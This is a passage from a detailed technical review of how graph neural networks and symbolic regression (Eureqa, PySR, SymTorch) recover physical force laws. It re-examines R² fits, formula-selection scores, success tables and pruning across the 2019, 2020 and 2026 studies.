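Under the 1/r and 1/r² laws, the fits can hardly have used the full force. The published message formulas lack m₁, and a message proportional to m₂ cannot match a force proportional to m₁m₂ when m₁ varies between receivers. If the masses are independent of the distances, the best possible fit has

R² = (mean of m₁)² / (mean of m₁²) = e/e² ≈ 0.37

for the distribution of masses in these simulations. The bottleneck networks scored between 0.993 and 1.000. So unless the formulas and the R² values came from different networks, the "true force" in these fits was really the acceleration, as in the 2019 paper.

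For springs, the published message formula contains no mass, and the same calculation shows that the messages must have been compared with the force rather than the acceleration. A fit to accelerations would again give an R² of about 0.37, because 1/m₁ has the same distribution as m₁ in these data, but the reported value is 1.000. A high R² in the table therefore means that the messages match either the force or the acceleration, whichever does not contain the receiver's mass.

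In *Graph Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning*, Li and Kim found the same omission with a different edge function. It builds its output from sums and products so that they could read a formula directly from its weights. They trained it with an L1 penalty on 100 message components. Under the 1/r and 1/r² laws, the largest components contained m₂ but not m₁. Li and Kim suggest that their edge function had too few layers to multiply all the variables together. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why m₁ was also missing from the messages of the more flexible 2020 networks.

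Leaving the receiver's charge out of the messages would lower R² much more. Suppose the edge function outputs q₂r̂/r² and the node function multiplies the summed messages by q₁. The predictions can still be perfect, but the messages equal the force for the half of receivers with q₁ = +1 and its exact opposite for the half with q₁ = −1. A single fit across all receivers then has an R² of 0.

This may have happened in the L1 networks trained on charges. If so, the matrix relating messages to forces depends on the receiver, which the freedom described earlier allows. Separate fits for positive and negative receivers would show whether this happened, but Cranmer and colleagues report only combined fits.

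### Similar errors, different messages

Cranmer and colleagues measured prediction error on new simulations, generated from a different random seed. The values below are average absolute errors in the acceleration. Because the laws produce accelerations of very different sizes, only errors in the same row can be compared.

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, plane | 49 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
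| Charge, space | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| Damped spring, plane | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Damped spring, space | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| Short-range cutoff, plane | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 1.8 |
| Short-range cutoff, space | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 1/r, plane | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 1/r, space | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| 1/r², plane | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 1/r², space | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
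| Spring, plane | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| Spring, space | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 3.8 |

Tan and colleagues used the same simulator to generate data for four particles in the plane. In their data, spring accelerations have a standard deviation of about 7.5, so an error of 0.05 is tiny. Accelerations for charges have a standard deviation of about 240, so errors of around 50 are large. The networks trained on charges in the plane therefore fall well short of the perfect prediction that the derivation assumes.

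For springs in two dimensions, the standard, bottleneck and L1 networks predict almost equally well, with errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045, but the R² values for their messages are 0.032, 1.000 and 1.000. Under the 1/r law in two dimensions, the standard network predicts slightly better than the L1 network, although its R² is 0.000 and the L1 network's is 1.000.

For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network has the lowest error of the four networks and also the lowest R². Under the 1/r law in two dimensions, the KL network has a high R² of 0.796, even though its error is about 45 times that of the standard network. In these experiments, the accuracy of the predicted accelerations is a very poor guide to whether the selected message components match the forces.

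The L1 network has the lowest error, alone or tied, in nine of the twelve systems. Most of its leads over the next best network are small, and Cranmer and colleagues give one value per network with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the ranking could be chance. The gap between the KL network and the others is too large and consistent to be chance, except possibly for the charges in two dimensions.

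### The other 98 components

The low R² of a standard network is weaker evidence about what its message contains than the high R² of a bottleneck network, because it covers only two or three of the message's 100 components, while the bottleneck network's R² covers the whole message.

In the earlier example of mixed content, one component held the x-force plus the sender's mass. If the unrelated part of such a component has 30 times the variance of the force, the component's R² is 1/31, or about 0.032, which matches the value for the standard network on springs in the plane. Picking the components with the largest variance makes this problem worse because it favours those with the most unrelated content. The standard network's training does not discourage large variations that the node function then cancels or ignores.

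An L1 penalty discourages extra terms in the messages, and Li and Kim's formulas show this effect. In the successful runs they report for springs and the 1/r law, every component was zero except the two or three that carried the force. Under the 1/r² law, some small terms remained in a third component, even though the force needed only two.

A fairer test of the standard network would fit the force from all 100 message components, but Cranmer and colleagues fitted only in the other direction, from the force to the messages. A high R² on this test would still need to be compared with the result for an untrained network of the same size, because a hundred different functions of the same two particles can often add up to a reasonable approximation of a force even without training.

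## How is an equation fitted to the messages, and which laws were recovered?

The linear fits compare messages with forces that the researchers already know. To get a law without that knowledge, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of the trained edge function and had a program search for a short formula connecting them. In 2020 they published several recovered laws, two examples of failure, and a table of successes for all four kinds of network.

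### Preparing the data

For each network, the researchers ran the edge function on random pairs of particles from the training data and kept 5,000 rows of inputs and outputs. This is a tiny fraction of the available data. One snapshot of eight bodies contains 56 ordered pairs, so about 90 snapshots would supply that many rows, and each system had ten million snapshots. A small sample keeps the search fast because the program must evaluate every candidate formula on every row, and a formula with two or three adjustable numbers hardly needs more data.

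The masses, charges, displacements and distance make seven inputs in two dimensions and eight in three. Cranmer and colleagues left out the velocities, which affect only the damped spring among these forces.

The search fits one number at a time, and a message has several components. Cranmer and colleagues fitted only the most significant one, ranking the components as they had for the linear fits. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked why they did not use the others. One component is often enough to show how a force depends on distance, mass and charge, because all components of a force along the line between two bodies share that dependence. But one component can't determine the whole vector, because a component that follows the y-force, for example, contains no information about the force along x.

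### The evolutionary search

The formulas published in 2019 and 2020 came from Eureqa, a commercial program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson. PySR, which Cranmer described in 2023, is an open-source program for the same task. Both run an evolutionary search, which keeps a collection of formulas, randomly changes the better ones and repeats this many thousands of times. Users cannot see Eureqa's internal settings, but Tan and colleagues summarise how PySR works.

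PySR stores each formula as a tree. In m₂Δx/r², the division is at the top, with the product of m₂ and Δx on one branch and r² on the other. The search begins with several separate populations of these trees. Within a population, the program draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and compares their fitness, which combines accuracy with simplicity. The fitter formula usually but not always wins, so a poor formula that is close to a good one has some chance of surviving.

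The program then copies the winner and changes the copy. A mutation alters one part of the tree, for instance by turning a division into a multiplication, adding a variable or deleting a branch. For example, replacing r with r×r in Δy/r gives Δy/r². A crossover swaps branches between two formulas. If one formula is (32Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ and another contains the branch 20m₂Δx, swapping that branch with 32Δx turns the first formula into (20m₂Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³, which has the right form for a message under the 1/r² law. The program may reject a change that makes the formula less fit.

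After a round of such changes, the program simplifies some formulas, for example by rewriting x + x + x as 3x, and adjusts their constants to fit the data better. Without this adjustment, the search could easily discard a correct form. In the 1/r² example below, m₂Δy/r³ needs a factor of about −142, and with a factor of 1 it would fit slightly worse than a constant.

Formulas also occasionally move from one population to another. The program keeps the best formula found so far at each level of complexity. Tan and colleagues ran PySR for 7,000 iterations on 5,000 rows, with a maximum complexity of 25. Fitting an edge function took about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max chip.

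The user decides which operations the formulas may contain. In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In 2020, they added powers, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons and IF(a, b, c), which returns b when condition a is true and c otherwise. A formula's complexity is the number of operations, constants and variables it contains. Cranmer and colleagues counted each power, exponential, logarithm and IF as three operations.

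### Choosing one formula from the list

The longest formula on the list normally has the lowest error, so accuracy alone cannot decide between them. Cranmer and colleagues chose the formula with the highest selection score. For a formula with complexity c and error E, where the next simpler formula on the list has complexity c′ and error E′, the score is

−(ln E − ln E′) / (c − c′).

A formula scores well if it reduces the error by a large factor for each unit of complexity it adds. The scale of the messages is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the score, because doubling every message leaves the ratio between E and E′ unchanged. The 2019 paper used the mean squared error, and the 2020 paper used the mean absolute error, which gives less weight to very large errors.

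The 2020 paper prints the full list for one component of the bottleneck network trained on the 1/r² law in two dimensions. If the message is a linear transformation of the acceleration, the formula should be a weighted sum of m₂Δx/r³ and m₂Δy/r³, perhaps plus a constant. The scores in the last column are calculated from the printed errors.

| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error | Selection score |
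|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0148 | 1570 | – |
| 3 | −0.474Δy | 1559 | 0.004 |
| 5 | −0.282m₂Δy | 1551 | 0.002 |
| 6 | −7.32Δy/r | 1521 | 0.020 |
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 914 | 0.255 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160 | 0.435 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131 | 0.099 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.319 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.248 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.416 |
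| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.012 |

From complexity 8 to 12, the formula gains the sender's mass and another power of r, and the error falls from 914 to 160. The natural logarithm of 914/160 is 1.74, and dividing it by the four added units of complexity gives a score of 0.435, the highest on the list. From 18 to 20, the error falls from 42.3 to 18.4, for a score of 0.833/2 = 0.416. The last step adds two units of complexity but reduces the error by only 2%, so it scores 0.012.

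The score therefore selects −142m₂Δy/r³. This formula has the right dependence on distance and on the sender's mass, but it leaves out Δx. The formula at complexity 20 contains both displacements and has about a ninth of the error. It scores lower because the score compares each formula only with the one just before it, and the drop in error from 160 to 18.4 is spread over four steps and eight units of complexity.

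The result also depends on how the search happened to write the formula. The printed complexities fit a count of 2 for each division and 1 for everything else, with r³ written as r×r×r. On this count, taking m₂ outside a bracket saves two units. The formula at complexity 20 is equal to

(6.07 + m₂(19.9Δx − 154Δy))/r³,

which has complexity 18 and the same error of 18.4. If Eureqa had found this version, it would have replaced the formula listed at 18, and its score would have been ln(69.4/18.4)/2 = 0.66. The formula with both displacements would then have won easily. The list contains the best formulas the program found, which are not always the best possible.

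Close encounters largely determine the errors in this list. This message component has a typical size of about 30 when the sender has mass 1 and the two bodies are 1.8 apart, the average distance at the start. The constant formula's average error is 1,570, so rare pairs at very short distances must contribute most of it. Formulas with the wrong power of r do badly on those pairs, which makes it easy to tell 1/r² from 1/r, but a formula's average error is a poor measure of its accuracy for ordinary pairs.

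The paper gives a second list of formulas for the 1/r law in the plane, and in that list the full form scores highest. This formula, (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r², has complexity 16, reduces the error from 2.48 to 0.466 and scores 0.84. The best formula with only one displacement, −15.6m₂Δx/r², scores 0.68. Apart from a factor of ten, the top-scoring formula is the same as the one from 2019, (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r². Two networks trained separately would be very unlikely to arrive at the same mixture of Δx and Δy, so the second list probably comes from the 2019 network, with the messages in different units. If so, it isn't an independent replication.

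Tan and colleagues list PySR's candidate formulas for one message component of a network trained on the 1/r² law with pruning, which switches off message components during training. Here PySR did take m₂ outside the bracket. The formula selected by score has complexity 18, weights Δy at 0.59 times Δx, and scores 0.354. A formula with complexity 16 that gives Δx and Δy the same weight scores 0.340. The margin is small enough that a slightly different sample of pairs could change which formula is selected.

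Cranmer and colleagues justify the score by reporting that it gave the best results in tests on a variety of known equations. Someone searching for an unknown law would do well to read the whole list of formulas. In the 1/r² example, the error falls steadily from 160 to 18.4 and then abruptly stops falling, which points to the formula at complexity 20 even though its score is not the highest.

### Why the search needs the network

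The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues asked for a comparison with symbolic regression without a network. Their published answer is the counting argument and the failed attempt to fit the accelerations of six bodies directly, both mentioned earlier.

The counting argument uses an invented problem. Each example has 100 time steps with five numbers each, or 500 inputs. A function g turns the five numbers at each step into one by adding an exponential and a cosine, and a second function f squares the sum of the 100 results. A formula in the raw inputs would contain 100 exponentials and 100 cosines. Even a search that assumes the structure f(Σg) must find f and g together, because the data contain only the final output.

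If each of the two functions has 10⁹ candidates, searching for both together means testing 10¹⁸ pairs, which would take about 32,000 years at a million tests per second. A trained network allows a separate search for each function, and at the same rate the two searches would take 33 minutes in total.

These times are only illustrative, because evolutionary programs do not test every candidate. They improve formulas step by step, as in the 1/r² list, where each useful addition lowered the error. In a joint search, a good candidate for g lowers the error little until the program also has a reasonable f, so the search has fewer useful steps to follow.

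In the direct attempt, Eureqa had the features of all six bodies as inputs. As an example of the results, Cranmer and colleagues print this formula for the acceleration of body 2 in the x-direction:

0.426/(367y₄ − 1470) + 2.88×10⁵x₁/(2080y₄ + 446y₄²) − 5.98×10⁻⁵x₆ − 109x₁

The formula contains neither the position of body 2 nor any masses. Moving the whole system sideways would change the predicted acceleration but not the real one. The prediction also becomes infinite whenever body 4 crosses the line y = 0, however far it is from body 2.

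This failure is unsurprising because the correct formula is long. In the plane, the acceleration of one of six bodies is a sum of five terms, and the distance in each term has to be written out in coordinates. The full formula has a complexity of about 130, counted the same way as in the 1/r² list.

The two searches also differed in their inputs. The search on the messages used displacements and distances, while the search on the raw data used the features of each particle. If the raw-data search had been given displacements and distances for all five neighbours, the correct formula would have a complexity of about 54. That is more than twice the limit of 25 that Tan and colleagues set for PySR, so the search would probably still fail, but the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the network from the benefit of better inputs.

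A NeurIPS reviewer suggested a third option, which is to build the graph network itself from the operations that the formula search uses. Li and Kim later did something similar when they made an edge function from sums and products.

### Recovered laws and failures

Cranmer and colleagues reported these formulas as successes. In the expected forms, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are unknown weights and b is an unknown constant.

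| System and network | Expected form | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r, plane, bottleneck (2019) | m₂(a₁Δx + a₂Δy)/r² + b | (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r² |
| Spring, plane, L1 (2020) | (a₁Δx + a₂Δy)(1 − 1/r) + b | 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025 |
| 1/r², space, bottleneck (2020) | m₂(a₁Δx + a₂Δy + a₃Δz)/r³ + b | (0.021m₂Δx − 0.077m₂Δy)/r³ |
| Short-range cutoff, plane, L1 (2020) | r(a₁Δx + a₂Δy) beyond r = 2, otherwise 0, + b | IF(r>2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038 |

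The spring formula is the most convincing of the four. Its Δx terms cancel at r = 0.60/0.60 = 1 and its Δy terms at r = 1.37/1.36 ≈ 1.007, close to the simulated spring's rest length of 1, the distance at which it exerts no force. The regression was not constrained to use the same rest length in both directions or to match the correct value. Tan and colleagues later recovered a rest length of 1.0005 from a bottleneck network.

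The 2020 paper gives a different expected form for springs, (a₁Δx + a₂Δy)(r − 1) + b. This must be a mistake, because a force of size 2(r − 1) has the x-component 2(r − 1)Δx/r. The recovered formula includes the missing division by r and agrees with the simulator.

The short-range formula has the correct cutoff at r = 2. It multiplies the displacements by r, so the size of the force grows as r². Cranmer and colleagues give two versions of this force in their paper. Judging by the r² growth, the data behind this formula probably followed the version in the main text.

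The formula recovered for the 1/r² law in three dimensions lacks Δz, as a NeurIPS reviewer noticed, although the expected formula printed beside it includes Δz. The omission may be harmless, because a message component can follow a direction almost perpendicular to the z-axis, which makes the true weight on Δz close to zero. But the selection score can also remove a displacement that matters, as it did with Δx in two dimensions, where the missing weight was about 13% of the remaining one. We can't tell which happened here without the formula's error or the rest of the list of candidate formulas.

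The 2020 paper also prints two failures. From the KL network trained on springs in space, Eureqa produced

0.57Δy + 0.32Δz.

This is the force of a spring with a rest length of zero. It pulls at every distance, whereas the true spring pushes two bodies apart when they are closer than 1. Only about 8% of pairs in space start that close in the simulations, so the program could get the sign of the force right for most pairs without finding the repulsion.

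From the standard network trained on the 1/r law in space, Eureqa produced

(0.041 + m₂ IF(Δz>0, 0.021, 0.067))/r.

The formula has the correct dependence on m₂ and 1/r, but it depends on direction only through the sign of Δz, and its value is always positive. A component of an attractive force must change sign when the sender moves to the opposite side of the receiver, so this message component mixes information about the strength of the interaction with content that is not a force.

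### Successes by type of network

The draft sent to reviewers stated that the method recovers "many analytical expressions". One reviewer asked how many and requested a table marking each experiment as a success or failure, which the published paper includes. For this comparison, Cranmer and colleagues switched from Eureqa to PySR so that every search had the same settings and the same number of mutations.

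| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, plane | no | yes | no | no |
| Charge, space | no | yes | no | no |
| 1/r, plane | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/r, space | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/r², plane | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1/r², space | no | yes | yes | no |
| Spring, plane | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Spring, space | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Successes** | **0 of 8** | **8 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

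For three of the four kinds of network, the R² of the linear fit perfectly separates the successes from the failures. The search succeeded on every bottleneck and L1 network with an R² of at least 0.947 and failed on every network with an R² below 0.04. A graph network with the right structure is not enough to make the search work, since all eight standard networks have separate edge and node functions and the search recovered no law from any of them.

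Among the KL networks, a higher R² did not always mean that the search recovered the law. It recovered the 1/r law in space from a network with an R² of 0.332, but failed to recover the 1/r² law in the plane from a network with an R² of 0.770. Two other KL networks, one trained on springs in space and the other on the 1/r² law in space, both have an R² of 0.214, and the search succeeded only on the one trained on springs.

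A search can succeed despite a low R² for at least two reasons. First, R² covers as many message components as the force has, while the search fits only the most significant one, which may match the force much better than the rest. Second, random noise in the messages lowers R² but does not necessarily prevent the search from finding the law. If a message component equals a force component plus independent noise with 3.7 times its variance, R² is about 0.21, but over 5,000 rows much of the noise averages out and the correct formula can still have the lowest error.

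The KL network for springs in space is a success in this table, but Eureqa's formula for the same kind of network is one of the two printed failures. Cranmer and colleagues write that, given enough time, the two programs gave equivalent results for formulas this simple. Eureqa may have stopped too early, or the two searches may have used different trained networks. An evolutionary search also makes random choices, so two runs on the same data can end with different formulas. The table lists one result per network and no success rate over repeated runs.

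Cranmer and colleagues do not define what counts as a successful recovery. They present the 1/r² formula without Δz as a recovered law, so a "yes" may mean only that the formula has the right dependence on distance, mass and charge for some of the displacements. Reconstructing the complete force would require formulas for as many message components as the force has, and these formulas would together have to cover every direction.

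Tan and colleagues fitted equations to two message components from each network and marked partial recoveries separately. For charges, one of the bottleneck network's formulas contained only Δx and the other only Δy, so together they cover both directions. In one of the networks trained on springs, both formulas contained only Δy, so no combination of them gives the force along x.

Some of the formulas counted as successes contain terms that do not belong in the law. One formula from an L1 network trained on the 1/r² law is m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³. At a distance of 0.1, Δx + Δy is never larger than about 0.14, so the 0.435 contributes at least three times as much as the correct terms. At a distance of 3, Δx + Δy can be as large as 4.2, and the extra term matters much less. The formula has a recognisable inverse-square form, but it would predict close encounters badly if used in place of the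 edge function.

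## How far does the result depend on sparsity and message size?

In 2020 the formula search recovered every law in the success table from the bottleneck networks and none from the standard networks. That comparison used one trained network of each kind per system and only two message sizes, either 100 components or as many as the force has. Cranmer and colleagues had also varied the message size in 2019 and tested how well the networks generalized to extra bodies. In 2026 Tan and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison and added a fifth kind of network.

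### Adding bodies after training

In the 2019 test, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks with different message dimensions, L, on the 1/r² law in three-dimensional space. They trained some networks only on six-body systems and others only on four-body systems, then measured the prediction error on systems with other numbers of bodies. When L was above 3, the error rose steeply with the number of bodies. Networks with L = 2 or L = 3 generalized better.

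If the messages are forces, an extra body should cause no trouble, since it only adds one more term to the sum. Cranmer and colleagues concluded that the networks with larger messages had "cheated" slightly, by learning the force law in a combination of the edge and node functions instead of in the edge function alone.

That may be right, but a network with large messages can fail this test even if its messages contain the exact forces. Suppose a fourth message component holds the sender's mass, and the node function learns to ignore the sum of these masses. In training on six bodies, that sum covers five masses. With twelve bodies it covers eleven, and training doesn't determine how the node function responds to a sum that large. The test shows that large messages generalise worse to bigger systems, but it doesn't show where the network computes the forces.

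The result for L = 3 also suggests that any offsets in these networks were small, because a constant added to every message would cause an error that grows with each extra body.

The result for L = 2 is harder to interpret, because two numbers cannot determine a net force with three components. If the messages carry only the x- and y-parts, net forces of (6,2,1) and (6,2,5) give the node function the same summed message. Cranmer and colleagues describe the messages of these networks as a projection of the true forces. Such a network could have a fairly steady error as bodies are added and still never predict accurately, so a steady error does not show that the messages have enough components.

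The paper suggests setting the message size L to the smallest dimension that can carry the necessary information, which is 3 for forces in three-dimensional space. If that number is unknown, it suggests reducing L "until the loss drops off", which presumably means until the predictions get worse.

### The 2026 repetition

Tan and colleagues used the 2020 simulator with four particles in two dimensions. For each law, they ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 steps and kept every fifth step. This should give two million snapshots, but they report one million. They used 70% of the snapshots for training and 15% for the final test. Both functions in each network had three hidden layers, one more than in 2020. Training each network took 100 passes through the data, or about 1.1 million weight updates.

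Four of the five kinds of network are those from 2020. The fifth, the pruned network, starts with large messages and loses message components during training. The table gives the average absolute error of the predicted accelerations on the test data. The last column is the standard deviation of the true accelerations, calculated from the variance that Tan and colleagues report.

| Law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruned | Standard deviation |
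|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 18.20 | 19.12 | 18.06 | 39.80 | 19.40 | 238 |
| 1/r | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 15.40 | 0.28 | 9.4 |
| 1/r² | 24.07 | 25.25 | 21.67 | 57.80 | 23.77 | 314 |
| Spring | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 7.29 | 0.23 | 7.5 |

Tan and colleagues do not say whether they kept each simulation whole when they split the data into training and test sets. If they shuffled the snapshots, most test snapshots have a close neighbour in the training data, five steps earlier or later in the same simulation. The test errors would then be lower than on new simulations, which Cranmer and colleagues used for testing in 2020.

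As in 2020, the KL networks predict much worse than the others. Under the 1/r law, always guessing the average acceleration would give a mean absolute error of at most 9.4 per component. The KL network's error is higher, at 15.40, unless the reported figure adds the two components together. Random noise in the messages cannot explain this directly, because Tan and colleagues used the message means instead of random draws for evaluation.

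The KL network's error is 59 times the standard network's under the 1/r law and 30 times for springs, but only 2.2 times for charges and 2.4 times under the 1/r² law. This is probably because the penalty doesn't scale with the accelerations. In the earlier example, a precise message component raised the KL penalty by 6.3. That is large compared with the standard deviation of spring accelerations, which is 7.5, but small compared with the standard deviations of 238 and 314 for the two less affected laws. If so, the strength of a penalty depends on the units of the data, and the same setting can reduce accuracy much more under one law than another.

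### Which components had the right form

Tan and colleagues fitted a formula to two components of each network's messages and judged whether it had the form of the true law. Many of the successes are qualified, as the labels in the table below show. "Yes" means the correct form without qualification, and "constant" means the correct form with a small constant added to one term. The other labels mark formulas that have the right form but include only one displacement. "Split" means that one component contained Δx and the other Δy, "Δy only" means that both contained only Δy, and "one" covers the remaining cases.

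| Law | Component | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1 | no | split | no | no | yes |
| Charge | 2 | no | split | one | no | one |
| 1/r | 1 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1/r | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | constant |
| 1/r² | 1 | one | yes | one | split | yes |
| 1/r² | 2 | no | yes | no | split | yes |
| Spring | 1 | Δy only | yes | yes | split | yes |
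| Spring | 2 | Δy only | yes | one | split | yes |

At least one of Tan and colleagues' labels seems to be wrong. They mark the first L1 component for the 1/r² law as having one displacement, but the formula they print for it, m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³, has both displacements and an added constant.

The standard networks did better than in 2020. Four of their eight components have the correct form, though three of the four need a qualification. So a network with 100 components and no penalty can have components that follow the true law.

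A stricter test requires the two formulas from one network to give the whole force vector together, so they must cover both directions in the plane. Assuming that no two formulas are multiples of each other, the bottleneck and pruned networks pass for all four laws. The L1 network passes for 1/r and springs, the KL network passes for 1/r² and springs, and the standard network passes for none. By this measure, the 2026 results agree with the 2020 results about the standard networks.

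In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues fitted only the most significant component, so the fairest law-by-law comparison with the 2026 experiment uses component 1 and counts a partial form as a success. On that basis, the bottleneck and L1 networks each had the same outcome in both years for all four laws in the plane. The standard and KL networks each had the same outcome for only two laws. The KL search succeeded on 1/r and springs in 2020, and on 1/r² and springs in 2026.

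Different settings may have caused these changes. Tan and colleagues used an extra hidden layer, a different amount of training, and a different set of permitted operations in their search. But networks with identical settings can also learn different messages if they start from different random weights. Both papers report one result per network, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to chance. The gap between the bottleneck and standard networks is consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but a single "yes" or "no" for a KL network is weak evidence.

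The code for the KL networks may also contain an error. In the public notebook for this experiment, SymTorch ranks the components correctly but then passes message values to the formula search instead of the positions of the chosen components, so the code as written would not fit the intended components. The notebook's example uses a bottleneck network and doesn't run those lines, and Tan and colleagues may have used different code for the published table.

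### Does pruning find the dimension by itself?

To prune the messages, Tan and colleagues repeatedly ran 10,240 randomly chosen data points from the validation set through the edge function, measured how much each message component varied, and set the components with the lowest variance to zero. Pruning finished 65% of the way through training. For the remaining 35%, about 380,000 updates, the network trained with only two active components.

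They describe pruning as similar to a bottleneck, with the advantage that the user does not need to know the system's dimension beforehand. They write in the caption of their error table that pruning works "while automatically discovering the optimal dimension". But they also describe the procedure as removing components until the number matches the system's dimension, which leaves open how the stopping point is determined.

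In the released software, SymTorch, the user must enter the final number of components when setting up pruning, and the *API Reference* gives no default value. The program moves from the initial number to the final number on a fixed schedule. At each scheduled step, it keeps the components with the largest standard deviation and switches off the others. It does not check whether the predictions have become worse, so it cannot detect whether it has removed too many components or too few.

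The notebook for the graph networks uses an older version of this function and sets only the schedule when calling it, so the final number of message elements was presumably set when the network was built. According to the notebook's text, pruned and bottleneck networks have only two message elements. Choosing two for a two-dimensional simulation relies on the same knowledge as building a bottleneck.

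A small example in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* shows what happens when the user asks to keep more components than necessary. The target is y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄ plus noise. A network turns the inputs into 32 components, and a linear layer combines them into y. The user asks for two components to remain after pruning, one for each term of the formula.

| Pass through the data | Active components | Average loss |
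|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 0.00254 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.00220 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.00221 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.00202 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.00187 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.00183 |

The loss hardly changes as pruning removes components, and pruning stops at two because the user chose that number. One component would have been enough, since the output is a single number and the second layer is linear, so the first network could have computed all of y in one component. The two remaining components are both mixtures of x₀² and sin x₄. Because there is one more component than necessary, the data do not determine which mixtures the network uses.

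Someone who doesn't know the dimension could still use pruning by reducing the messages of several networks to different final sizes and looking for the size below which the error jumps, as Cranmer and colleagues advised in 2019. For forces in the plane, the error should jump when messages go from two components to one. The 2020 and 2026 error tables don't show this jump because neither includes a network with one or three message components.

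Pruning may also have an advantage over a bottleneck because training starts with a large network. In 2020 the bottleneck networks usually predicted slightly worse than the L1 networks, and Cranmer and colleagues speculated about a link to the lottery ticket hypothesis. This is the idea that a large network trains well because some small part of it happens to start with good random weights. The 2026 table shows no clear benefit from starting large. The pruned network has a lower error than the bottleneck only under the 1/r² law, by 6%, and its error for springs is 44% higher.

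After pruning, the message dimension L equals the force dimension D, so the derivation for bottleneck networks applies. The pruned networks' success therefore supports the claim that L = D is enough, but adds little evidence about sparsity itself.

### What an L1 penalty favours

An L1 penalty may be the better option when the dimension is unknown, because the user does not have to specify a final number of components. In the dark-matter data, where nobody knew the right dimension, it left only one of 100 components active. However, a low L1 penalty does not guarantee a small number of components.

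If a message has one component for each axis, a force of (3,4) in the plane is sent as two numbers whose absolute values sum to 7. If a third component represents the direction (0.6,0.8), the edge function can send (0,0,5) instead, and the node function can recover the force as 5 × (0.6,0.8) = (3,4). The absolute values now sum to 5, so the penalty is lower with three components than with two. With a hundred components, each for a different direction, the penalty would fall by about a fifth, averaged over all force directions. No single component would then be a linear function of the force, although the force would still be a linear function of the whole message.

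A network can also reduce the message penalty by making all its messages smaller. If the edge function divides every message by 100 and the node function multiplies the sum by 100, the predictions stay the same and the message penalty falls to a hundredth. The penalty on the weights is far too small to prevent this.

Despite this, the L1 networks that Cranmer and colleagues trained on springs and the 1/r law had an R² of 1.000, so their two largest components followed the force linearly. Training evidently did not end in the many-direction solution in these cases, perhaps because a component that follows the force linearly is easier to learn than one that switches on for certain directions. The success of the L1 penalty is therefore an experimental finding, without the guarantee that L = D provides for a near-perfect predictor.

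The penalty's strength may also have differed between the two experiments. Cranmer and colleagues divided the L1 sum by the number of messages. Tan and colleagues give the same formula but describe the divisor as the total number of parameters in the messages. If their code follows that description, their penalty was a hundred times weaker. This could be one reason their L1 network recovered only one of the two components under the 1/r² law.

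### Why did the L1 networks fail on charges?

In 2020, the L1 penalty failed most clearly on charged particles, where R² was close to zero. Cranmer and colleagues do not explain this failure, and they write that they make no general claims about when the formula search will succeed or fail. The explanations below are therefore conjectures.

The penalty may have been too weak for charges in two dimensions, where prediction errors were around 50 and unrelated content in the messages would have added relatively little to the total loss. The results in three dimensions count against this explanation. The L1 network's error there was 0.94 for charges and 3.4 under the 1/r² law, so the penalty had more influence relative to the error in the charge network. Yet the 1/r² network had an R² of 0.977 and the charge network failed. Large forces in close encounters cannot be the whole explanation either,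 since both laws produce them.

These two laws differ mainly in the charges, which makes the sign explanation from the R² comparison more plausible. In that explanation, the message contains only the sender's charge q₂, and the node function multiplies the summed messages by the receiver's charge q₁.

Two observations count against it. First, the bottleneck networks had the same freedom but did not use it, since their R² for charges was high. Tan and colleagues also report a formula containing the product q₁q₂ from their pruned network. Second, if the message were q₂ times the displacement over r³, the search should have found that formula easily, because it is shorter than the true law. Cranmer and colleagues accepted formulas without the receiver's mass as successes. They may have rejected a formula without the receiver's charge because it gives the wrong sign for half of the receivers,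 but they do not report finding one.

In the 2026 L1 network for charges, symbolic regression failed on the first message component but found the correct form with one displacement for the second. So an L1 penalty does not always remove the charge law from the messages, and at least part of the 2020 failure may depend on the training run or on which component the researchers examined.

### Forces in the components nobody fitted

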